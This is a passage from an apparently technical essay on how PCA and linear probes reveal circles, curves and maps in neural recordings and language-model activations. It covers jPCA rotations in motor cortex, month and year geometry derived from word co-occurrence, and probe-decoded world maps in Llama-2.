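Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, described the same data more simply. They sorted the 218 neurons by when their activity peaked and found that the neurons peaked one after another, in roughly the same order for every movement. A consistent order is enough to produce a rotation, just as plotting a sine against a cosine gives a circle.

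Lebedev and colleagues then simulated neurons that each produced a single bell-shaped burst of random strength. The simulation included nothing specific to the motor cortex. The table compares the results of standard jPCA, which subtracts each neuron's average across movements, with the results without this subtraction.

| Data | Standard jPCA | Without subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | Circles | Circles |
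| Real recordings, with movements shuffled separately for each neuron | Noise | Circles |
| Simulated neurons peaking in sequence | Noise | Circles |
| Simulated neurons peaking together | No circles | No circles |

The two results marked as noise depended on small details of timing. When Lebedev and colleagues started the sequence later for half the movements, standard jPCA produced circles again. They also used ordinary linear regression to fit the real recordings to a circle and to a figure of eight. Both fits worked, even for movements left out of the fitting, although nobody believes the motor cortex is organised around a figure of eight.

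Dyer and Kording cite this study as showing that jPCA finds rotations even where none exist. That slightly overstates the result, since jPCA found no circles when the simulated neurons peaked together, and the sequence in the real recordings did exist. The weak point is inferring a mechanism from the sequence. Neurons might peak in order because they are connected, because they receive a common input, or because they belong to successive stages of processing. Lebedev and colleagues point out that jPCA would find rotations even in combined data from different monkeys, whose neurons are not connected to each other.

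*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) describes how early shuffling tests destroyed too much of the data's structure to be informative. Defenders of the dynamical view later developed a stricter test, which compared the recordings with artificial data that had the same averages and correlations. In this test, the dynamical structure was more than a by-product of those simpler features. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies the same test to recordings from people with paralysis.

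The test needs enough neurons, though. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) found that rotations that were significant in the full recordings were no longer significant when the analysis used only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals. A negative result from a small recording is therefore not good evidence that a rotation is trivial.

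Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that rotations and waves of activity travelling through a population are usually the same phenomenon. Other researchers have reported rotations in many brain areas, including in people listening to speech and in sleeping monkeys, so rotations are not specific to controlling movement. Artificial networks have produced rotations both with and without recurrent connections, so a rotation also does not show how a network is wired.

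More direct evidence came from an experiment that tried to change the order of neural activity. The University of Pittsburgh's *neural population activity is a one way highway* describes how Batista, Yu and colleagues used a brain–computer interface to let animals see and try to control their own neural activity, and challenged them to produce their natural sequences in reverse. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the animals could not do so, even with visual feedback and a reward. This supports the claim that the underlying circuit constrains the order of activity, which the circles on a jPCA plot could not establish.

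## Why do months form a circle and years a curve in language models?

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported circles in the activations of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the results. One group responded to days of the week, and its second and third components put the seven days on a circle in calendar order. Another group gave a circle of months, and a third, in GPT-2 small, put the years of the twentieth century in order along a curve.

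The circles look flat only because they are plotted in two dimensions. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted the days and months from Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that the loops bend up and down. The years in GPT-2 small formed a strand that wound through all three dimensions but stayed almost perfectly in order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between the year and its position along the strand. Researchers call such bends ripples, and the 150 character counts mentioned earlier also lie on a rippled curve.

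PCA produces circles, open curves and ripples from any smooth data on a ring or a line, so what remains to be explained is why language models represent neighbouring months and years similarly. Karkada and colleagues trace the similarity to how often words appear near each other in text, which we can count directly.

### From word counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j appear close together. If words were scattered at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from chance with

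Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Two words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts have M = 0. If they appear together three times as often, M = 1, and if they never do, M = −2.

Programs such as word2vec adjust the word vectors until the dot product of any two is roughly the value of M for that pair. The result is approximately the leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. We computed the scores of the four towns in the same way, using the similarity matrix K instead of M. We can therefore predict how PCA will arrange the months by taking their twelve rows and columns of M, centring this small table and finding its eigenvectors.

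In real text, M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and training can keep strong patterns of either sign, so Karkada and colleagues can predict the shape of the arrangement of months but usually not its overall size.

### The circle of months

Suppose the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February appear together as often, relative to chance, as June and July. The small table is then circulant, like the one for twelve points on a ring, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. Apart from overall scale, month number m has the coordinates

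(a₁ cos 30m°, a₁ sin 30m°, a₂ cos 60m°, a₂ sin 60m°, a₃ cos 90m°, …)

The first two coordinates go round a circle once a year. The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the kernel. Karkada and colleagues use exp(−d/σ), where d is the interval between two months and both d and σ are in units of half a year. They add up this similarity over every way round the calendar, because an "April" near a "January" may refer to the following April or the previous one. For many evenly spaced points, the sizes are then

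aₙ² = 2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²)

With σ = 0.3 (just under two months), the first pair of components has 2.4 times the variance of the second pair and 4.8 times that of the third. When σ is large, the variance of the nth pair falls as 1/n², the same rate as for a random walk.

The loop of months ripples because the third component is a higher-frequency wave that rises and falls twice a year. Since cos 2φ = cos²φ − sin²φ, the loop follows the surface of a saddle, and Karkada and colleagues call the shape a "calendar Pringle" after the crisp. This component's scores alone don't show how similar two months are, because it gives January and July the same score although months half a year apart are the least alike.

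### The open curve of years

The year 2020 isn't next to 1700, so historical years lie on a line with two ends. Let x run from −1 for the first year to 1 for the last. With the kernel exp(−d/σ), the components alternate between sine waves, sin kx, and cosine waves, cos kx minus their average. For a sine wave, the frequency k has to satisfy

tan k = −σk

and a similar equation fixes the frequencies of the cosine waves. The variance of each wave is again proportional to 2σ/(1 + σ²k²).

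With σ = 2, the first two waves are exactly the ones that Diaconis and colleagues derived for the horseshoe. The frequencies are not whole-number multiples of one another, because the waves' ends do not have to meet as they do on a ring. Plotting the first two components gives an open curve, and each later component adds a faster ripple. These ripples help a linear probe distinguish nearby years.

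### Comparing the theory with real text

Karkada and colleagues tested their assumption on 2.7 billion words of cleaned text from English Wikipedia. They counted words within 16 words of each other as appearing together, and gave closer pairs more weight. Pairs of months the same interval apart had similar values of M, and the averages closely followed the exponential kernel. The value for a month paired with itself did not fit, but like equal noise at every item, this leaves the waves in the same order. The years also fitted an exponential kernel once the researchers added a constant, which centring removes.

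They then estimated σ from these counts and drew the predicted curves without using any word vectors. The curves closely resembled PCA plots of both word vectors built from Wikipedia and activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. Plotting the later components for the years against each other gave the expected Lissajous curves. These comparisons are mostly by eye, but the theory left little room to adjust the predictions.

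Some of the mismatches have clear causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that, around those dates, how often two years appear together depends on which years they are as well as on the interval between them. In Gemma 2 2B, years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar because each digit is a separate token. This similarity still depends on the interval, since years a century apart share their last two digits, but it comes from how the years are written, not from what happened in them.

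Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit for months on a smaller, 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. They replaced the value of M for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same interval apart, and these averages explained 87 per cent of the variation. The four largest eigenvalues were 2.17, 1.59, 0.88 and 0.76. These are close to the two equal pairs that perfect symmetry would produce, like the 1.98 and 0.98 in our invented ring of twelve points.

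They also compared each month's predicted position with its actual one, after rotating each pair of components to fit. The average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match, and fell to 0.35 when they shuffled the names of the months.

### Removing every pair of months

The circle doesn't depend only on months appearing together, as in "from June to July", because it survives when those pairs are erased from the statistics. Karkada and colleagues set every month-with-month entry of M, the table of statistics, to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. They then built 1,000-dimensional word vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors closely matched the erased co-occurrences.

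The information remained in how often the months appear with other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite. December and January therefore have similar rows in the table even if the entry for that pair is blank. Vectors with far fewer dimensions than there are words can keep only the strongest patterns in the table, and the seasons are one of these.

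A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and becomes more common around it:

P(i at time t) = Pᵢ [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

where g is a bump with the same shape for every word and an average of zero. If words are otherwise independent, then

Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K measures how much the two bumps overlap. Co-occurrence now depends only on the interval between the two favourite times, so translation symmetry follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The erased block has only 144 entries however large the vocabulary is, so with enough seasonal words its removal barely matters. Real words are less uniform than this (the bump for "Christmas" must be much narrower than the one for "beach").

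Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months in a table that contained only those words and the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it, since people use them all year round. However, Karkada and colleagues identified seasonal words by how closely their vectors followed the known order of the months, so the test shows that a few such words are sufficient, but not that they are common. Adding more randomly picked words also reduced the error, though more slowly, which is better evidence that the effect is widespread.

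### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extended the theory beyond rings and grids. In mathematics, a group is a collection of moves that can be combined and undone, such as shifting every month forward by some number of places. They proved that if a group of moves leaves the co-occurrence of a set of words unchanged, the word vectors consist of standard functions associated with that group. These functions are sines and cosines for shifts around a ring, and spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a globe, for rotations of a sphere.

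| Items | Moves | Predicted shape | Variation explained by the symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months in Wikipedia | Shifting the calendar | Circles | 87% |
| 24 chords in Bach's chorales | Transposing and inverting | Two interleaved circles | 82% |
| 188 stars and constellations in a language model | Rotating the sky | Sphere, then faster waves | 49% |

The chords are the major and minor triads in 371 Bach chorales. Their first two components form the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory in which C is next to G and F, its closest relatives in harmony. In order of pitch, C would be between B and C sharp, so the first wave completes five cycles over the twelve notes of the scale. The slowest wave comes first only if similarity fades along the ordering we chose.

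The star example comes from Berdnikov and Liokumovich, who found stars arranged on a sphere inside several large language models. The first three spherical harmonics are the three coordinates of a point on the sphere, so the theory predicts that the leading components will form a sphere. It also predicts a block of five faster waves, followed by a block of seven. Storan and colleagues found such blocks in the right order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the best match to the first block had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true positions in the sky, compared with 0.12 for shuffled positions. But the prompts had asked about closeness in the sky, which may have brought out this arrangement.

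Evidence that text contains the same pattern is weaker. Of 24 astronomy books, Storan and colleagues used the four in which co-occurrence correlated significantly with the cosine of the angle between two objects. That cosine is the similarity that the first three harmonics produce, so the selection favoured the result they were looking for. The first block matched with a cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions. The next block is a fairer test, and it matched with a cosine of 0.39, compared with 0.27 for shuffled positions. They argue that the books are too short, and in their simulations 32 to 64 times as much text gave a match as good as the language model's.

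### Circles with other origins

A smooth kernel in the text does not guarantee a circle in the model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text. They then trained a small network to compress each record into fewer numbers and rebuild it. When the network compressed each record to 1,000 numbers, its learned vectors for the months formed a circle. PCA on the raw records also produced a circle.

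The circle makes compression easier. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so if their vectors point in similar directions, the presence of one helps the network rebuild the other. When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't add the word by mistake. As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, it could put each month at right angles to the rest, and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals stayed in order for longer as the dimensions increased. Adding dimensions wouldn't remove the circle in word2vec, because its training rewards vectors whose products match the co-occurrences. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and it's less clear how strongly that favors either a circle or separate directions.

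Circles can also appear when no two items occur together more than any others. Networks trained on modular addition, where totals wrap around as on a clock, often put the numbers on a circle. In the version that Prieto and colleagues studied, each pair of numbers appeared only once, so the circle could not have come from co-occurrence. The network needed the sine and cosine of each number to compute the answer. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrences in the training data. This is a useful first step, but a language model could learn a circle from co-occurrences in text and also need it for a task.

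The waves in the vectors for ordinary numbers have another source. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 in many models and found strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A kernel that fades smoothly with distance doesn't explain these, because it would put slow waves first. The same periods appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because writers prefer round numbers. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, the waves remained, even though the numbers no longer had any meaningful neighbours.

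These waves do not always reveal a number's last digit. A coordinate that is high only for multiples of ten repeats every ten numbers but cannot distinguish 13 from 17. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the last digit, scoring them from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect accuracy. A transformer trained on normal text scored 85. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger ten-number wave but scored no better than chance, because larger differences among numbers with the same last digit obscured the wave. The transformer also scored no better than chance when trained on the randomly drawn numbers. The frequency of each number is therefore enough to produce the waves, but a usable code for the last digit requires numbers to appear in meaningful contexts.

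### Distances along the curve

Modell and colleagues treat a concept such as the year as a set of values with distances between them, and assume that the model represents nearby values by similar vectors. If similarity depends on distance in the same way everywhere, at least over short distances, lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept. In their explanation, the curve bends because this lets later layers calculate more with simple weighted sums. If the years lay on a straight line, a weighted sum of the coordinates could only rise or fall steadily. Adding a coordinate proportional to the square of the year allows a sum that peaks in the middle of the century. This is a reason why the bends might be useful, but they could still have come from word counts.

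Measuring distances along the curves of months and years can show where translation symmetry fails. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, length along the curve had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between dates. For years in GPT-2 small, equal intervals did not have equal lengths. The fit was much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of the model's release. On that scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. They chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so it needs testing on other models. Still, a model trained on recent web pages may well distinguish recent years more finely. PCA would still return waves along such a curve, but they would be squeezed together at the recent end.

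The sine formula describes a complete circle, including points that correspond to no word. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents times between the days of the week. If the circle represented continuous time, late Monday should lie well on the way to Tuesday. Adjacent days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but naming an hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. The hour mostly appeared in a separate component, almost at right angles to the circle. In tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages, the activations for weekdays formed seven clusters with little between them. Engels and colleagues had interpreted similar small shifts as a sign of continuous time. The clusters fit a simpler explanation, in which the text contains only seven weekday names and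 researchers add the curve through them.

### How the case differs from genetics

The mathematics is the same as for genetic maps, except that distance is measured in months instead of kilometres. But researchers know more about where the similarity comes from for words. Cavalli-Sforza's group had to infer a process from the shape of a map. Karkada and colleagues could measure the kernel directly in the text, and they knew how training turns counts into word vectors. They could also test the explanation by altering the counts and building new vectors, an experiment that geneticists can't do with the spread of farming in prehistoric Europe.

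Even so, we only partly understand the process. Writers may mention neighbouring months together, or mention each with the same weather and holidays. The experiment with the erased pairs removed the first kind of evidence and still produced nearly the same circle, so we cannot infer from the circle which kind a model relied on, just as a PCA plot could not distinguish McVean's two pairs of villages. Vectors built only from word counts also have the circle, so finding it in a language model is weak evidence that the model has inferred that the calendar repeats.

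### What word counts leave out

The theorems apply to static word embeddings. Their success with language models has been observed but not proved, and Karkada and colleagues connect it to earlier findings that these models learn which pairs of words go together before they learn more complicated patterns. The theory also covers only words that differ along a continuous scale, so it does not explain, for example, the shapes that appear when some concepts are subtypes of others.

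"May" is also a verb, and that use pulls the word's static embedding away from the circle, so Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components for their word vectors. Storan and colleagues instead tried to count only the month. In their sample, "may" occurred 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months. They kept only the 3,129 cases with a number or another month in the right position beside it, which raised the match with the theory from 0.90 to 0.96.

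A language model can do this sorting itself. When Karkada and colleagues gave the model only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When they gave it the sentence "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer and the circle became rounder. The counts can explain where "May" belongs on the circle, but not how the model uses the rest of the sentence to move it there.

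## What does a world map decoded from a language model show?

The best-known map from a language model came from probes rather than from PCA, which produced the circles of months and curves of years. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) collected the names of places, people and events with known positions in space or time. They ran each name through Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activation at the name's last token. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations, and tested the probes on names not used in training. For the largest model, the predicted positions of the test places formed a recognisable map of the world.

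The table gives the results for that model, Llama-2-70B. R² is the share of the variance in the true coordinates or dates that the probe's predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

| Dataset | Names | Example | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | Caspian Sea | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | Fenway Park | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | Borden Avenue Bridge | 0.359 |
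| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | Cleopatra | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Stephen King's *It* | 0.885 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | Pilgrims arriving in Mecca | 0.746 |

The scores rose over the first half of the layers, then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Small neural networks scored barely higher than linear probes, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. New York had the lowest score, which Gurnee and Tegmark had expected because few texts mention a particular bridge or school.

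In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics or form representations that reflect the real world. They took the maps as evidence that the models form such representations, and wrote that the models possess "basic ingredients of a world model". They did not say that a map amounts to a full model of causes and effects, and only conjectured that the models use it for prediction.

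### What the probe learns from the coordinates

Unlike PCA, a probe learns from the correct positions and can use directions along which the activations vary little. It can combine 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 8,192 in Llama-2-70B. When Gurnee and Tegmark ran PCA on the activations, the first several components separated items by type, not by location.

PCA can lead researchers to mistake a wave pattern for evidence of history. A probe carries a different risk, because it can learn a geometry from the coordinates researchers supply, which they may then attribute to the model. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves gave an example. Suppose the activations record only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe can assign each direction its country's latitude, such as 39 for Portugal and 64 for Finland, and do the same for longitude. Its predictions will form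 a good map of the world, although the model has no information about where any country is.

Testing the probe on randomly chosen place names doesn't expose the problem. If Porto is in the training set and Braga is in the test set, their activations are probably similar because both names appear in text about Portugal. The probe has learned that activations like these belong at about 41° north and 8° west, so it places Braga correctly. Nearly every place in the test set has close neighbours in the training set.

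Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also left out one whole country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they calculated the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For world places in Llama-2-70B, the share averaged 0.07 when the place's country was in the training set and 0.16 when it was left out. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures made almost no difference (0.115 and 0.119), but leaving out a borough of New York raised the share from 0.26 to 0.43, close to chance.

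The omitted countries usually appeared in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself has learned geography. They acknowledged that features for regions spanning national borders could produce the same result. For example, if Portugal is missing from the training set, Spain is still in it, and text about the two countries has much in common.

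### Why smooth similarity is enough

Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear probe can read positions from vectors whose components are waves. Their theorem covers items spaced evenly on a ring, or on a grid that wraps around at its edges, where the similarity between two items depends only on the distance between them. It also requires slower waves to have more variance than faster ones, as they do with the exponential kernel.

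On a ring, let position x run from −1 to 1. The PC scores are sines and cosines of x, and a linear probe can add them up with any weights. One such sum gives x itself:

x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The sine that completes n cycles accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x. These happen to be the same shares as those of the components of a random walk. A probe that uses only the first r components leaves out the fast waves at the end of the sum. For a large number of items, the share of the variance it misses is at most

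12 / (π²(r − 1)) on a ring

6 / (π²(√(r/π) − 0.71)) on a map

With 20 components, a probe on a ring has an error of at most 6.4 per cent. A probe on a map needs about 300 components to do as well, because most of the map's slow waves vary in both directions at once and don't help the probe recover either coordinate. So with r components, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to 1/r on a ring and 1/√r on a map.

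The kernel determines how strong each wave is, but it doesn't appear in these formulas because the probe can compensate for a weak wave with a large weight. This compensation is imperfect in real data, where large weights also amplify noise.

A ring is a difficult case because position jumps from 1 back to −1 where the ring closes, and reproducing a jump takes many high-frequency waves. A territory with edges has no such jump. If the components of a square territory were pure cosine waves, its two perpendicular gradients would together account for 98.6 per cent of the variance in both coordinates. An R² above 0.9 is therefore ordinary for smooth data.

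Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on word vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 randomly chosen years and testing them on the other 60. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components. With 60 components, the probe could fit the 60 training years perfectly, and the error on the test years rose sharply. A ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, removed this peak. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes also had a ridge penalty, so their high scores on test items do not come from this kind of overfitting.

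### Maps of the 48 states

The US states offer a direct comparison between a kernel and a language model. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of two of the 48 contiguous states depends only on the distance between their centres:

M = 10 exp(−d/20)

where d is in degrees of latitude. They computed the eigenvectors of this table and drew them as PC maps. The states are too irregular to give perfect waves, but the leading components still varied slowly across the country. PC maps from Wikipedia word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B looked similar. As with the four towns, someone who knew only where the states are could have drawn these maps in advance.

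This evidence is weaker than the evidence for months and years. Karkada and colleagues chose the numbers 10 and 20 by eye, though they report that other choices barely change the shapes. They also asked Gemma for "the location of the US state" followed by its name, which may have brought out geography. They left out Gemma's first component, which was high for states with two tokens in their names, such as New York and West Virginia. The largest difference among the states in Gemma therefore reflected spelling, and the geographic components came after it.

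### Maps from word counts

Researchers recovered maps from word statistics before large language models. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) recounts that in 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities with latent semantic analysis, which uses data on which words occur in the same documents. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh that recovered the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that the language models BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec did.

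Gurnee and Tegmark replied that the earlier studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities, and that the largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had 345 million parameters. Both points are fair, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own, much larger datasets.

Barenholtz did this for the 39,585 world places and 37,539 historical figures. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, which ignores word order and context, and used the same kind of probe and the same training and test split. Three widely used sets of static vectors gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with about 0.88 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B. The probe therefore reached more than half of Llama-2-7B's R² on both tasks without using a language model.

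He also looked for the words that make this possible. In one set of vectors, the names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of western places were closer to the names of American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. "Dengue" and "Mozambican" were associated with the south. The similarity of place names to individual words like these had correlations of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude, and a probe can combine thousands of such similarities.

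Averaging word vectors gives Trinity College in Dublin and Trinity College in Cambridge the same vector, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The next table compares representations on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Where two numbers appear, the first is for latitude and the second for longitude.

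| Representation | R² | Median error | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Averaged Wikipedia2Vec word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13 / 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25 / 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36 / 0.24 |

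Identifying the place each name refers to closed much of the gap. For year of death, the article vectors scored 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's 0.82. The comparison is uneven, because the article vectors come with each place already identified, whereas the language model has to infer it from the name. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the datasets.

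Coordinates predicted from the article vectors and from Pythia have about the same R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent lowers it more than putting many places slightly off. Pythia must therefore get close more often but also make some very large mistakes. Someone who wanted to know where a place is would usually do better with Pythia.

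### Countries and the places inside them

Barenholtz tested what a high R² requires by scoring a simple rule that looks up each place's true country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. The rule scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 model, even though it predicts the same position for every place in Russia. Nearly all the variance in the coordinates lies between countries, so R² provides very little evidence about whether a model can tell the north of a country from the south.

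He tested this by subtracting each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates and correlating what was left. Even Llama-2-7B did poorly (last column of the table). When he replaced each of its predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the variation in its predictions within each country made them less accurate overall.

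However, part of this weakness comes from the probe. Confusing one country with another produces the largest errors, so training mainly improves the probe's ability to tell countries apart. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that could be predicted linearly from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its overall R² was almost zero, as expected, but for Llama-2-7B the correlations within countries rose from 0.35 and 0.23 to 0.55 and 0.53. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about where places lie within a country, and the usual probe uses little of it.

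Static word vectors also contain some of this information. When he removed the part of the activations that GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the ordering within countries remained, so that part comes from something that averaged word vectors lack or that a linear comparison does not capture.

Llama-2-7B's advantage over GloVe was much clearer within continents, where its predictions had correlations of 0.80 with true latitude and 0.50 with true longitude, compared with 0.33 and 0.14 for GloVe. Much of this, too, comes from identifying the right country, since the country-average rule reaches 0.92 for latitude and 0.82 for longitude.

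For historical figures, the century matters even more than the country does for places. The dates span nearly 3,000 years, so predicting the year of someone's death from the century alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. Llama-2-7B's predictions were typically 95 years off, and within a century their correlation with the true year was 0.12. The plot therefore doesn't reliably show which of two people from the same century died first, even though it looks like a timeline.

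### Past the edge of the training data

Barenholtz also left out whole continents. Every representation then predicted latitude and longitude worse than a constant guess at the average of the omitted places would have done. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Its errors followed a pattern:

| Omitted continent | Median error in latitude | Median error in longitude |
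|---|---|---|
| Africa | 20° | 17° |
| Americas | 27° | 153° |
| Asia | 7° | 70° |
| Europe | 34° | 24° |
| Oceania | 54° | 148° |

The errors in longitude are largest for the Americas and Oceania, the westernmost and easternmost of the five continents. The errors in latitude are largest for Oceania and Europe, the southernmost and northernmost. The probe predicted longitude much better for Africa and Europe, which lie between the other continents from west to east.

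Similarity that falls smoothly with distance produces this pattern even if the items are perfectly arranged. Suppose the similarity of two years halves with every 50 years between them, and a ridge probe fits every year from 1700 to 1900 exactly. The probe's prediction for a year is the average training year, 1800, plus a weighted sum of that year's similarities to the training years. The year 1950 is half as similar to every training year as 1900 is, so the probe places it half as far from 1800, at 1850. It places the year 2000 a quarter as far, at 1825.

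A probe can fill a gap in the middle of its training data much more accurately than it can predict past the end. If the years 1841 to 1859 are missing, the same probe dates 1850 to 1849.5, because it has training years on both sides. Leaving out one country usually creates a gap of this kind, while leaving out the Americas removes one end of the map. This is probably why Gurnee and Tegmark's probes kept some of their accuracy when a country was left out, but Barenholtz's failed when a continent was left out.

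The probe's failure beyond the edge of its training data is evidence against a single straight direction for longitude across the whole world, because a probe could keep following such a direction. The model could still have a curved map, since a straight line fitted to part of a curved sheet would fail in the same way even if the places were arranged perfectly on it.

The language models had a small advantage on historical figures. Barenholtz divided the figures into five periods and held out one at a time. On the held-out periods, Llama-2-7B had an R² of 0.19, while the Wikipedia article vectors, which had matched it on randomly chosen names, fell to −0.27. Llama-2-7B's median error was between 97 and 133 years in the three middle periods, close to its 101 years on random test items, but it was 509 years in the earliest period.

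Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found the same limit with a method that uses very little training data. They chose a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late speeches, and scored every other text by its similarity to the late ones minus its similarity to the early ones. With only two pairs of places, the scores correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. The method also put days of a newspaper's world news from 2020 to 2025 in order when they fell between the chosen dates, but failed on days before or after them.

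Fading similarity is again enough to explain both results. Between the two ends, the score rises towards one end and falls towards the other. Beyond the last date, similarity to both ends fades, so the score falls back towards zero. Feuerstein and colleagues suggest that their time axis reflects gradual changes in the content of the news rather than a universal axis of time.

Another test was whether the embeddings treat longitude as a circle. Cities between Tokyo and Manhattan came out in the right order along a route across the Pacific, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180, so the model evidently doesn't store longitude simply as that number. But the scoring method would correctly order cities along any route on which similarity fades with distance, so the result does not require the model to know that the Earth is round.

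### Associations or a map?

Barenholtz concludes that a probe's accuracy on new names cannot distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. The country-average rule strongly supports this, because an impressive world map needs only a good guess at each place's country. Place names appear in text alongside languages, currencies and institutions, which all help with that guess. Similarly, Novembre and colleagues could predict where Europeans came from using two PC scores, but nobody concludes from this that DNA contains a model of Europe.

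Llama-2-7B's typical error is less than a third of the static vectors' error, and it orders places within continents far better. The number of dimensions does not explain this, because compressing its activations to 300 components, the same size as the static vectors, lowers R² by only one or two hundredths. Averaging the model's own input embeddings over the tokens of a name gives R² values of only 0.53 and 0.60, so most of the improvement comes from the model's layers.

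Barenholtz acknowledges that this advantage could come from richer associations or from something different in kind, and that his comparisons cannot fully separate the two. The largest language model he tested is a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, so models much larger than that may do better within countries or on missing continents. He proposes testing places whose locations differ from what their names and usual neighbours suggest. Paris, Texas, would be an example.

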